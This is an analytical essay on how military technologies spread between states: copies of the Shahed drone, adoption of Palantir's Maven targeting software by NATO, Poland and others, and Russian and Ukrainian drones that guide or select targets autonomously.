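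The best-documented copy of a long-range attack drone in Europe is Ukraine's. TechRadar's *Ukraine secretly photographed a Chinese drone factory* identifies it as the MICH 2000, based on China's ZTK-150. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine built a $48,000 long-range drone after covertly snapping Chinese factory photos*, it flies 2,000 km, and one destroyed a Russian Tu-95 bomber. It does much the same job as the Shahed, which Russia had been firing at Ukraine for years, so Ukraine may have learned to use such drones from Russia while copying the design from China. The one-way drones that the German firm Helsing is supplying to Ukraine are small weapons of a different type, not copies of the Shahed.

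Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both want their own drone industries and have relied heavily on foreign technology to build them. IISS doubts whether either can deliver the more complex types. Iran has fired large numbers of Shaheds at the Gulf states, so they have seen the weapon up close and have a strong motive to respond to it, regardless of any American offer through CENTCOM's multinational force.

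### Was there a success to copy?

Ukraine shoots down or jams most of the Gerans that Russia launches. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 54,538 launches in 2025 and 7,263 hits, or 13 per cent. On the night of 26 December, Russia launched 519 drones, of which 25 hit. These totals include decoys, which made up about 40 per cent of launches late in the year. Among strike drones alone, the December hit rate was 29 per cent, and it could exceed 70 per cent on nights with smaller raids. Large raids have the lowest hit rates partly because Russia uses them to exhaust Ukraine's air defences so that its missiles get through.

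The proposal for an American Shahed reached Horowitz in May 2024. Ukraine intercepted 97 per cent of the Gerans that month, up from 77 per cent in February, which makes it less likely that the Pentagon was copying the drone because it was hitting its targets.

Horowitz's own explanation was that he wanted a cheap weapon in which quantity would make up for quality. The argument has force, but it depends on how many drones get through. At the $80,000 that RUSI estimated for a Geran in 2024, a 97 per cent interception rate meant that Russia paid about $2.7 million for each drone that got through, more than the price of a Tomahawk, which has a far heavier warhead. At $70,000 a drone and the hit rate of December 2025, nineteen months later, each hit cost about $240,000, which made the weapon a good bargain.

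Supporters of cheap drones reply that even a failed attack hurts the other side. Horowitz and Kahn put the price of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and of the much simpler Coyote at $125,000, so shooting down a $35,000 drone can cost far more than launching it. The attacker keeps this advantage only while the defender has no cheaper weapon. Ukraine now makes an interceptor drone for about $2,500, according to Defense One, and in March 2026 Cooper told Altman that US forces were often using $10,000 weapons against $100,000 drones.

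LUCAS has no public hit rate. When Altman asked what the drones had struck, Cooper answered, "Good ones." Cooper has praised the drones, but he is also a commander who wants more of them. The United States was copying the Shahed's price and production method at least as much as its record of results.

Russia and Iran, the two states with the longest experience of the Shahed, have been moving away from the cheap version. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3 and was reorganising production around its faster successors. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) records Cooper telling the Senate in May that Iran had given up $35,000 drones for jet-powered ones with better sensors. He was defending his own campaign, but his account matches the Russian pattern. The United States is going the other way. In November it was paying the robotics firm Machina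 $9 million to prove that the firm could build LUCAS in container-sized factories near the front (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). If cheap interceptors spread, the United States may end up with large numbers of a weapon that Russia has already had to redesign.

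## Software that recommends targets, from Project Maven to NATO buyers

Armies have adopted software that recommends targets, even though it leaves no wreckage for engineers to take apart, as they could a captured Shahed drone. By the end of November 2026, NATO's military headquarters and Poland had bought the American Maven Smart System, sold by the data-analysis company Palantir, and France was building a rival. Rogers's theory predicts that such software spreads mainly through allies and sellers, and the purchase dates mostly fit that prediction.

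### From a camera to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite firm Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The project's first software only detected objects in video, while the later Maven Smart System covers every step from raw data to the strike.

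An army looking for a missile launcher hidden in a town starts by collecting drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Many of these come in incompatible formats, which the software has to reconcile. CENTCOM's version of the software drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

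A computer-vision model trained on labelled images searches video for shapes that resemble launchers, vehicles or people. It draws a yellow box around each candidate on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or corrects the label.

A single detection is weak evidence, since the box may contain a cement lorry. The system therefore fuses its sources by placing their detections on one map and linking those that seem to come from the same object. If a drone films a vehicle at noon, a radar detects something on the same road ten minutes later and an antenna picks up a military radio there, the system combines the three into a single track. A mistaken link can attribute a soldier's radio signal to a builder's lorry.

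An army may track more potential targets than it can strike, so commanders decide what matters most and software can rank the targets accordingly. Analysts can now also question large language models in ordinary English and use them to look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven has relied on Anthropic's Claude for this, although the Pentagon broke with the company in 2026.

Once an officer has chosen a target, another algorithm lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one and orders the strike on the same screen. Burgos-Herrera, who works on such tools, stressed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the AI only informs the person who decides. Drones then film the result, and the new video goes back into the system.

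Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven does work that used to take eight or nine separate systems. The best public measure of its efficiency comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison covers speed and staffing in exercises without enemy fire, and it doesn't show whether the 20 people chose their targets as well as the 2,000 did.

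In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described several algorithms chained together, each building on the flaws of the one before. By simple arithmetic, four stages that are each right 95 per cent of the time produce a correct final recommendation only about 81 per cent of the time, if their errors are independent and nobody catches them. Human checks are supposed to catch the errors, but Khlaaf argues that people tend to accept what the algorithm proposes.

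A strike on an Iranian school in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell which stage of targeting failed. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that US intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. The site then went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. US officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Both accounts can be true. The mistake was in the outdated maps, which an analyst working by hand could also have trusted, but a faster process leaves less time to check them.

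### What the public could see of each use

US forces began using Maven's computer vision in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes an early strike during the October 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in north-western Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim.

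Journalists around the world covered that raid, but the software's part in it became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. For seven years, a foreign general staff could have studied the operation closely without learning that there was software to copy.

Google, Maven's first big commercial partner, withdrew in 2018, and Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System dates from 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. Few people outside the US government had seen the system in use when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

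Ukrainian forces then tried the practice more visibly, with both foreign and Ukrainian software. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, went to Kyiv in June 2022, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes how Ukrainian forces came to use the company's products to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Ukraine's own software included Delta, a battle-management system that puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared digital map, and Avengers, a defence ministry program that recognises enemy equipment in video. US forces also helped from outside the country, and a review of Manson's book in Lawfare credits Maven with contributing to Ukraine's defence.

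Israel used the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza from October 2023. The Israeli army advertised how quickly Gospel produced targets, but Lavender became known through six Israeli intelligence officers who described it to the magazine +972 for an article in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that it was wrong in about one case in ten, and that some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Neither side has published data that would settle the dispute.

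A foreign army could have learned a lot from that article, including the idea of scoring people as well as recognising vehicles, but not whether the method worked. The error rate estimates came from the officers' own sample checks, and the army that holds the records disputes their account of what the software was for.

In the Iran war, by contrast, the Pentagon was keen to talk. CSIS reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had the system. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) attributes that figure to CENTCOM, along with a total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Stanley giving the same total for 38 days, or about 340 a day.

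Those figures count targets that US forces hit. They do not show how many of them Maven proposed or how many came from lists that planners had drawn up before the war, as one would expect of many targets on an opening day. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, so the tenfold increase does not measure the effect of the software alone.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told the same conference as Stanley that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. "Everybody wants this because once they see the power of it", he said, they want to sign up. This sounds like a demonstration effect inside one military, though the available figures, which are rounded, don't show that the war sped up the growth. CSIS gives more than 20,000 users for May 2025, so the number multiplied by about 2.5 in the eight months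 before January and about doubled in the eight months after.

### When the buyers decided, and why they said they did

If the Iran war persuaded other states to adopt Maven, their interest should have begun after 28 February 2026. The table lists each state's earliest publicly known step towards adopting it.

| Who | Earliest known step | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO headquarters | Formal requirement, about September 2024 | Purchase on 25 March 2025 | System already in use in nine member states; faster intelligence, planning and targeting |
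| United States | Project Maven, 2017 | Order of 9 March 2026 to make Maven a permanent programme | Connecting sensors, forces and decisions across the services |
| Poland | Talks from 2023, memorandum in December 2024 | Contract on 27 November 2026 | Army's own review of its needs; compatibility with NATO commands |
| France | Test of its own system, Arcadia, in June 2026 | In service no earlier than the end of 2027 | Control of its own data |
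| Netherlands | Parliament's call for a European alternative, by June 2026 | None yet | Less reliance on Palantir |

NATO bought Maven eleven months before the war, so the war cannot have caused the purchase. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from NCIA, the agency that buys the alliance's communications and software, says the process took six months from requirement to contract. It says the system is meant for fusing intelligence, targeting, planning and quicker decisions. A representative of SHAPE, the alliance's operational headquarters, gave a more revealing reason in Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025), saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations".

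NATO's argument that the product was "proven" relies on other armies' experience, and so is partly emulation. A buyer that had skipped a competition would also be expected to say this. NATO considered only one product and bought it before showing it at an alliance exercise, where officials said that, for technical reasons, they would not formally test it alongside other systems. "Proven" may mean only that officers in nine countries had been using it, and some of them were probably using the American version.

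The war in Ukraine was under way throughout and gave NATO an obvious reason to want faster planning. hi-tech.ua's *Palantir artificial intelligence system adopted for NATO use*, citing the Financial Times, also gives pressure from China as a reason. A demonstration effect from Ukraine is therefore quite possible, but it would have been an unusual one. Anyone could watch videos of the drones, whereas much of what NATO officers knew about Maven in Ukraine came from colleagues who operated it.

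Nine days after the war's first strikes, U.S. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Officials can hardly have conceived and drafted an order of that size in nine days. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025, and Feinberg justified the order by citing long-standing plans to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. At most, the first week of fighting made the order easier to issue.

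Poland signed its contract with Palantir nine months after the war began. Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) puts it at $300 million over five years. The contract is harder to attribute to a demonstration effect because the two sides had been dealing with each other well before they signed it. Jones's *Poland signs AI deal with 'controversial' US tech firm Palantir* (2026) traces the talks to 2023. The Alioth Foundation dates a memorandum on cybersecurity to December 2024 and a letter of intent, which covered AI in operational planning, to 27 October 2025.

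The Polish government did not cite Iran in its stated reasons either. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026), the General Staff and other commands analysed what the army needed for command, reconnaissance and targeting. Officials also assessed how well the product would work with NATO's operational and strategic commands. The Polish version, called Saturn, will combine data from drones, satellites and radars, classify objects and help to choose targets. In early November, activists and some politicians marched to the presidential palace to demand an independent audit and a parliamentary debate before the ministry signed, which it did later that month.

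Poland signed its contract thirteen months after its letter of intent, more than twice as long as NATO took from requirement to purchase. That timing gives no sign that the war hurried Poland along. The war could still have influenced the price Poland was willing to pay or helped ministers resist the protests, but nobody has published the minutes that would show it.

### States that want the practice without the product

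The clearest statement that one state was responding to another's system comes from France, which decided against buying Maven. According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, called Arcadia a response to Maven and asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look elsewhere.

The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026) names Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus as the makers of Arcadia. France tried the system at a NATO exercise in Poland in June. Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026) reports that the French Army had also built its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre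 de solutions américaines »* (2026) expects Arcadia to enter service no earlier than the end of 2027.

France has therefore taken up the American idea but refused to buy from the American supplier. The head of its armed forces explained in Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) that control of data is a matter of sovereignty, and that France cannot leave it to China or the United States. This reason does not involve the Iran war. France tested Arcadia just over three months after the war began, and four large companies are unlikely to have agreed on, designed and built such a system in that time.

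German officials fear that Arcadia would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on France, according to internal notes obtained by Politico and summarised in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch House of Representatives has asked for an alternative to Palantir within two years, preferably from European firms. Switzerland may be the closest example of a state that watched others use Palantir's software and declined it. Rzeczpospolita reports that Palantir tried and failed in court to make a Swiss magazine print the company's reply to articles about the government repeatedly turning it down.

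These governments object to who owns the software and where the data go. None has objected to software recommending targets. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, blames a misinformation campaign for some of the hostility. That may explain part of the public mood, but governments could worry about relying on another country's software to fight their wars even without misinformation.

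### Britain, China, India and Israel's possible customers

Britain comes closest to saying that a foreign war convinced it. In May 2025 its defence ministry announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons, and Defence Secretary John Healey presented the plan as a lesson of the fighting in Ukraine. The British Army also uses Palantir's technology, according to The Insider, so Britain is an example of both a stated demonstration effect and a sale. Ministers often cite Ukraine when they ask for money, so Healey's explanation may not be the full reason for the programme, but the war did come first, as emulation requires.

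China has been working towards something similar for years. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which Chinese officers began to discuss in 2021. It calls for a network that uses big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's forces and direct strikes at them. The concept is too early to have been prompted by the invasion of Ukraine or the fighting in Gaza and Iran. It resembles the American plan for linking all the services, which the Pentagon had been publicising since 2019. If Chinese officers were copying that plan, they did so before any war had shown that it worked.

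India launched a battlefield surveillance system, Sanjay, in January 2025. It collects and fuses feeds from ground and aerial sensors into one picture for commanders, but the Indian government has not described it as ranking targets. Many armies with scattered sensors would want such a system, so India could as easily have developed the idea independently as copied it.

No foreign government has announced that it bought Gospel or Lavender. A secret sale is possible, but the two systems would be awkward to export because Israeli intelligence built them around years of surveillance of one small territory. A foreign army has no equivalent store of phone records and addresses for its own enemies, so the algorithms alone would be of little use to it. Palantir, which has many foreign customers and whose software Israel uses, denies any link to either system, according to Polskie Radio.

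### Why it moves through a seller and an alliance

Software for sharing data becomes more useful to each army as its partners adopt it. If NATO's 32 members each kept their own system and exchanged data directly with every other member, the alliance would need up to 496 links, one for each pair. With a common platform, each member needs only one. Breaking Defense points out that NATO has struggled for decades with incompatible radios and fuel nozzles. Maven began as a way to combine databases that the US military had kept apart, so it was already presented as a solution to this kind of problem.

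Poland has a good reason to buy the software that NATO's commands use, even if Maven's performance in war has never impressed its officers. The Bass formula treats any influence of earlier adopters as imitation, so such a purchase would raise the measured strength of copying. But the purchase would be closer to a response to the coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, though nobody has to issue a threat.

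The general who heads NATO's Allied Command Operations, which bought Maven, is by custom an American who also commands US forces in Europe. Those forces were already heavy users of the software. NATO staff could therefore learn about it from people under the same commander, with classified access that a foreign attaché lacks.

Sellers carry experience from one customer to the next. Palantir keeps a small team in Kyiv that adapts its products to conditions at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in May 2026 that Ukraine's partners could train their AI models on real data from the war, and that Ukraine got faster development in return. An army that later buys from such a partner gets some of Ukraine's experience built into the product. This can happen even if its officers haven't studied the war, and in that case a researcher would find no planning papers that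 cite it.

Buying from a vendor also reduces the adoption capacity a buyer needs, at least at the start. David told AFCEA's conference in June 2026 that his eight-person team had connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May* that another NATO command would get Maven that spring. Connecting systems is easier than changing how staffs plan and choose targets, and NATO has published little about whether staffs at those commands do either differently.

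A first purchase does not guarantee that the seller will win every later one. NATO held a competition for its new air command system and gave contracts to Anduril, Palantir and the French firm Athea, whose products it will try out and compare, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*.

Outsiders can see contracts, press releases and exercises, but rarely how armies use the software in combat. Airwars and the Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused a mistaken strike in February 2024 that killed a young man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson said there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. That may well be right, but only CENTCOM can check. Foreign armies without close ties to the United States face the same difficulty when they try to judge whether Maven is worth copying.

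### Somalia and the missing proof of results

An army may buy a system without being able to see whether it works. Airwars tried to find out what the earliest version of Maven had done in Somalia, where US forces had been striking the insurgent group Al-Shabaab for years. Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Airwars had recorded alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

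| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 per cent to a little over 20, but this rise is small enough to be due to chance, since the earlier figure rests on only about nine strikes.

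Other things changed besides the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rule that US forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm. A better test would compare Somalia with a place where the rules loosened in the same months but Maven had not arrived. Even that comparison would be rough, because the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the software.

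Shabibi accepts these limits and does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. He rightly concludes that there is no evidence for its advocates' claim that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Manson's account also makes an early improvement unlikely, since the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Somalia was not entirely new terrain for them, though, because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

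Supporters can fairly reply that nobody buys the 2017 software any more. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries do so. Palantir told Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Those claims are about what a newer system could do, but the public evidence for that system is mainly about its speed and number of users. Poland signed its contract nine days after Airwars published the study.

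## Drones that find and follow targets without an operator

Unlike Maven, a drone that steers itself carries its software onto the battlefield, and an enemy who finds an unexploded one may be able to read the software. Ukrainian specialists did so in the summer of 2026 with a Russian drone that had an unencrypted computer. Drone autonomy should therefore be easier for armies to copy than targeting software. But Russia and Ukraine also had a strong reason to develop it separately, since each was jamming the other's drones.

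### When the signal fails

The pilot of an FPV drone watches its camera feed and steers by radio. A jammer interferes with the radio link by transmitting noise, and it is stronger than the pilot's signal near the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance in open air. If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jamming is 400 times as strong as the pilot's signal. The drone also drops low at the end of its flight, where hills and trees can block the radio even without a jammer. Pilots therefore tend to lose the picture in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

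Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last seconds of its flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm. A pilot flew a small drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, saw a red flash that meant the software had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew itself the rest of the way. A tracker of this kind finds the target again in each new camera image and corrects the course to keep it in view. The firm's software can steer a drone for about the last 500 metres, and its neural network learned to recognise vehicles and tanks from hours of combat footage.

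Software that can only finish an attack does not help a drone that loses contact with its pilot before it gets within sight of its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near likely targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact from the moment of launch. Both armies responded by trying to automate more of the flight. They also turned to a much older remedy, a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and cannot be jammed.

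News reports tend to call all of these "AI drones", but the software can do any of several jobs.

| Job | What the software does | What a person still does | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Follows a chosen target and steers into it | Picks the target in flight | Both sides use it at scale |
| Navigation by camera | Compares the ground with stored images to stay on course without satellite signals | Sets the route or destination | Makers and investigators report it on both sides |
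| Automatic target selection | Looks for trained categories of object and picks one | Sets the area and the categories before launch | Russian combat tests, with some wreckage to examine; Ukrainian tests that officials describe |
| Coordinated groups | Lets drones recognise one another and act together | Launches the group | Small Russian groups; immature elsewhere |

A drone can do one of these jobs without the others, and each can go wrong in a different way. A drone that loses its lock will usually miss, while one whose selection software misclassifies what it sees may fly accurately into the wrong object.

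The Harpy has long selected its own targets, but it only has to recognise a radar signal, whereas a drone with a camera has to tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

### What Russia has fielded

In mid to late 2023, Russia began using a recognition module on the Lancet-3 loitering munition that could, in principle, memorise the image of a target and follow it. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War found videos of successful strikes on artillery and rocket launchers but none on camouflaged targets, and Western experts soon questioned how reliably the drone recognised anything. The thousands of recorded Lancet strikes are poor evidence that the module works, since an operator could have steered most of them to the target.

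The V2U is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead of about 3 kg, and its makers appear to have automated much more of the attack. By May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. Wings in different colours let the drones in a group recognise one another. The V2U has a camera, a laser rangefinder and a computer based on the Jetson Orin, a module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots. The drone has only one satellite-navigation receiver, which Ukrainian military intelligence took as a sign that Russia had stopped relying on satellite signals because of Ukrainian jamming, according to NV's *AI-driven drone used by Russia in Sumy poses new threat* (2025).

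Analysts disagree about whether a pilot can control Russia's V2U drone. In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar judged that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, because intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a router with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly the drone by video over the mobile network. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) also lists such a link. Russia may have built versions with and without the router, or dropped it later. If a V2U has a working link, no one can tell from its hardware whether software or a pilot chose the target.

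Better evidence comes from the city of Zaporizhzhia, where Russia began testing a modified version of its cheap Molniya drone in May 2026. On 6 July one exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian experts think no operator chose the final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six gave off no radio signals. The Jetson computer held terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object to attack. An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to find a target there, probably the propane tanks. The drone missed them because it failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

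The missing antennas make this case more persuasive than that of the V2U, because a drone that cannot receive a signal cannot take orders in flight. But nearly all the evidence came from Ukraine, a party to the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. In April she had written that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. The two statements are consistent if those casualties were injuries or if nobody could tie the deaths to the software.

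A chip by itself is much weaker evidence. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported finding a Jetson in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile, and concluded only that this "may indicate" the use of AI. It also found that Russia has begun fitting some Geran-2 drones with radar seekers, which the Harpy had and the original Shahed lacked.

### What Ukraine has fielded, and how often it hits

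Most Ukrainian systems that outsiders have seen leave the choice of target to a pilot. Dozens of units use The Fourth Law's drone, and the firm sells its guidance module for about $300. The best-known figures on results come from a March 2025 CSIS study, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent (cited in Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Carnegie Endowment). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the study found a three- or four-fold improvement, with one or two drones needed per target instead of eight or nine.

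These figures are only roughly consistent. A rise from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 is about four-fold, but a rise from 10 per cent would be seven- or eight-fold. A unit that needs eight or nine drones per hit has a success rate of about 12 per cent. The range probably reflects very different units and conditions. A drone can also reach its target without destroying it, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise. A proper test would have the same pilots fly with and without the software against the same jamming, but neither CSIS's figures nor the makers' come from such a test.

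Even a modest improvement would justify buying the module, however. If an FPV drone costs $500 and 15 per cent reach their targets, each arrival costs about $3,300. With the $300 module and a rate of 75 per cent, each costs about $1,070. The module pays for itself if it raises the rate above 24 per cent.

Some Ukrainian developers were less impressed, and one who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025. It worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and had trouble following moving ones. The Fourth Law's drone now takes over from its operator at about that distance, and it followed a moving car in a test. This may show seventeen months of progress, or only that following a target is easier on a test field than at the front.

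Ukraine is also working on drones that choose their own targets. In May 2025 a start-up reported the first autonomous missions of GOGOL-M, a larger drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said that such a mothership drone could find and strike targets itself. The defence ministry later said that neural networks on mid-range drones identify targets and tell decoys from real equipment (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). In July 2026 Fedorov disclosed that Ukraine was testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, and no count of the drones is public.

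Drones that find and follow targets without an operator are a small part of the drone war. Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, and the V2U launches of 2025 would come to less than one per cent of that. Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which it probably would not have done if software could replace them. Coordination between drones is the least developed capability, and the head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that reports of swarming were "overstated".

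### Who copied whom

| Date | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2023 | Recognition module appears on the Lancet-3 | At least one maker begins testing machine vision |
| February to March 2024 | Experts question the module after lock-on failures | Fedorov promises an "analogue" of the Lancet; Ukraine demonstrates machine vision a month later |
| Mid-2024 | Tyuvik attack drone with target homing on test; fibre-optic drones start to have an effect | A maker says its guidance algorithms are too weak |
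| May 2025 | Observer reports a group of six V2Us on 18 May | Start-up reports GOGOL-M missions on 26 May |
| May to July 2026 | Molniya tests in Zaporizhzhia | Tests in Crimea become public |

Ukraine would very probably have had terminal guidance in 2024 without the Lancet. Fedorov's promise of an analogue is the closest thing to an admission of copying, but engineers do not go from an idea to a working demonstration in a month. The maker who spoke in May 2025 must have started around mid-2023, roughly when the Lancet's module appeared. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the Ukrainian work to jamming. The Lancet may have helped Fedorov get money or attention for a project already under way.

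Reports of Russia's V2U group and Ukraine's GOGOL-M came eight days apart in May 2025, too close together for either side to have copied the other. The designs also differ, as Russia sent small drones in groups while Ukraine used a large drone to carry small ones.

Both sides also draw on the same suppliers. Russian and Ukrainian drones both carry Jetson computers. Bondar examined records of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors, while China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Such counts need care because one component can involve both countries. A Chinese firm, Leetop, built the V2U's computer around the American chip. Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own footage, and Russia adapts models released by Western and Chinese developers. Galton's problem would lead us to expect such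 similarities in parts and software between two armies with a common source. The two sides do not have equal access to the market, though. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* reports President Zelensky's suggestion that China restricted drone sales to Ukraine and Europe but not to Russia.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers would have given it another reason to want machines to do more of the fighting, whatever its enemy was building. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported that front-line units were at 50 to 60 per cent of their planned strength, and some were as low as 30 per cent.

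Fibre-optic drones are a better example of emulation, though they need no AI. Russia used them in growing numbers from mid-2024, while senior Ukrainian leaders at first dismissed them as low-tech. Front-line units wanted them, and by June 2025 the Ukrainian government was rushing to match Russian production. Rogers would have expected this, since soldiers can see that a cable works but need many attacks to learn whether a recognition module helps.

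According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia has also been copying Ukraine, trying to catch up with its Delta battlefield system. The institute cites a draft plan from May 2025 for a "Digital Sky of Russia" that would combine satellite and drone data. The planners meant to send the draft to the transport ministry and the space corporation, so it is only weakly connected to the fighting at the front.

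Captured software may now make copying easier. The specialists who opened the Molniya's computer could read its map images and list of targets, which they can use to design better decoys or train a similar model. If the module had been encrypted, they would have learned little more than which chip Russia buys.

### What combat footage passes on

Foreign developers can learn much more from footage of the war than from a video of a successful strike, which shows only that the drone hit something. To train a recognition model, they need thousands of examples of what the target looked like before the strike, including tanks under netting, burnt-out wrecks, plywood decoys and lorries seen through smoke or a failing video link.

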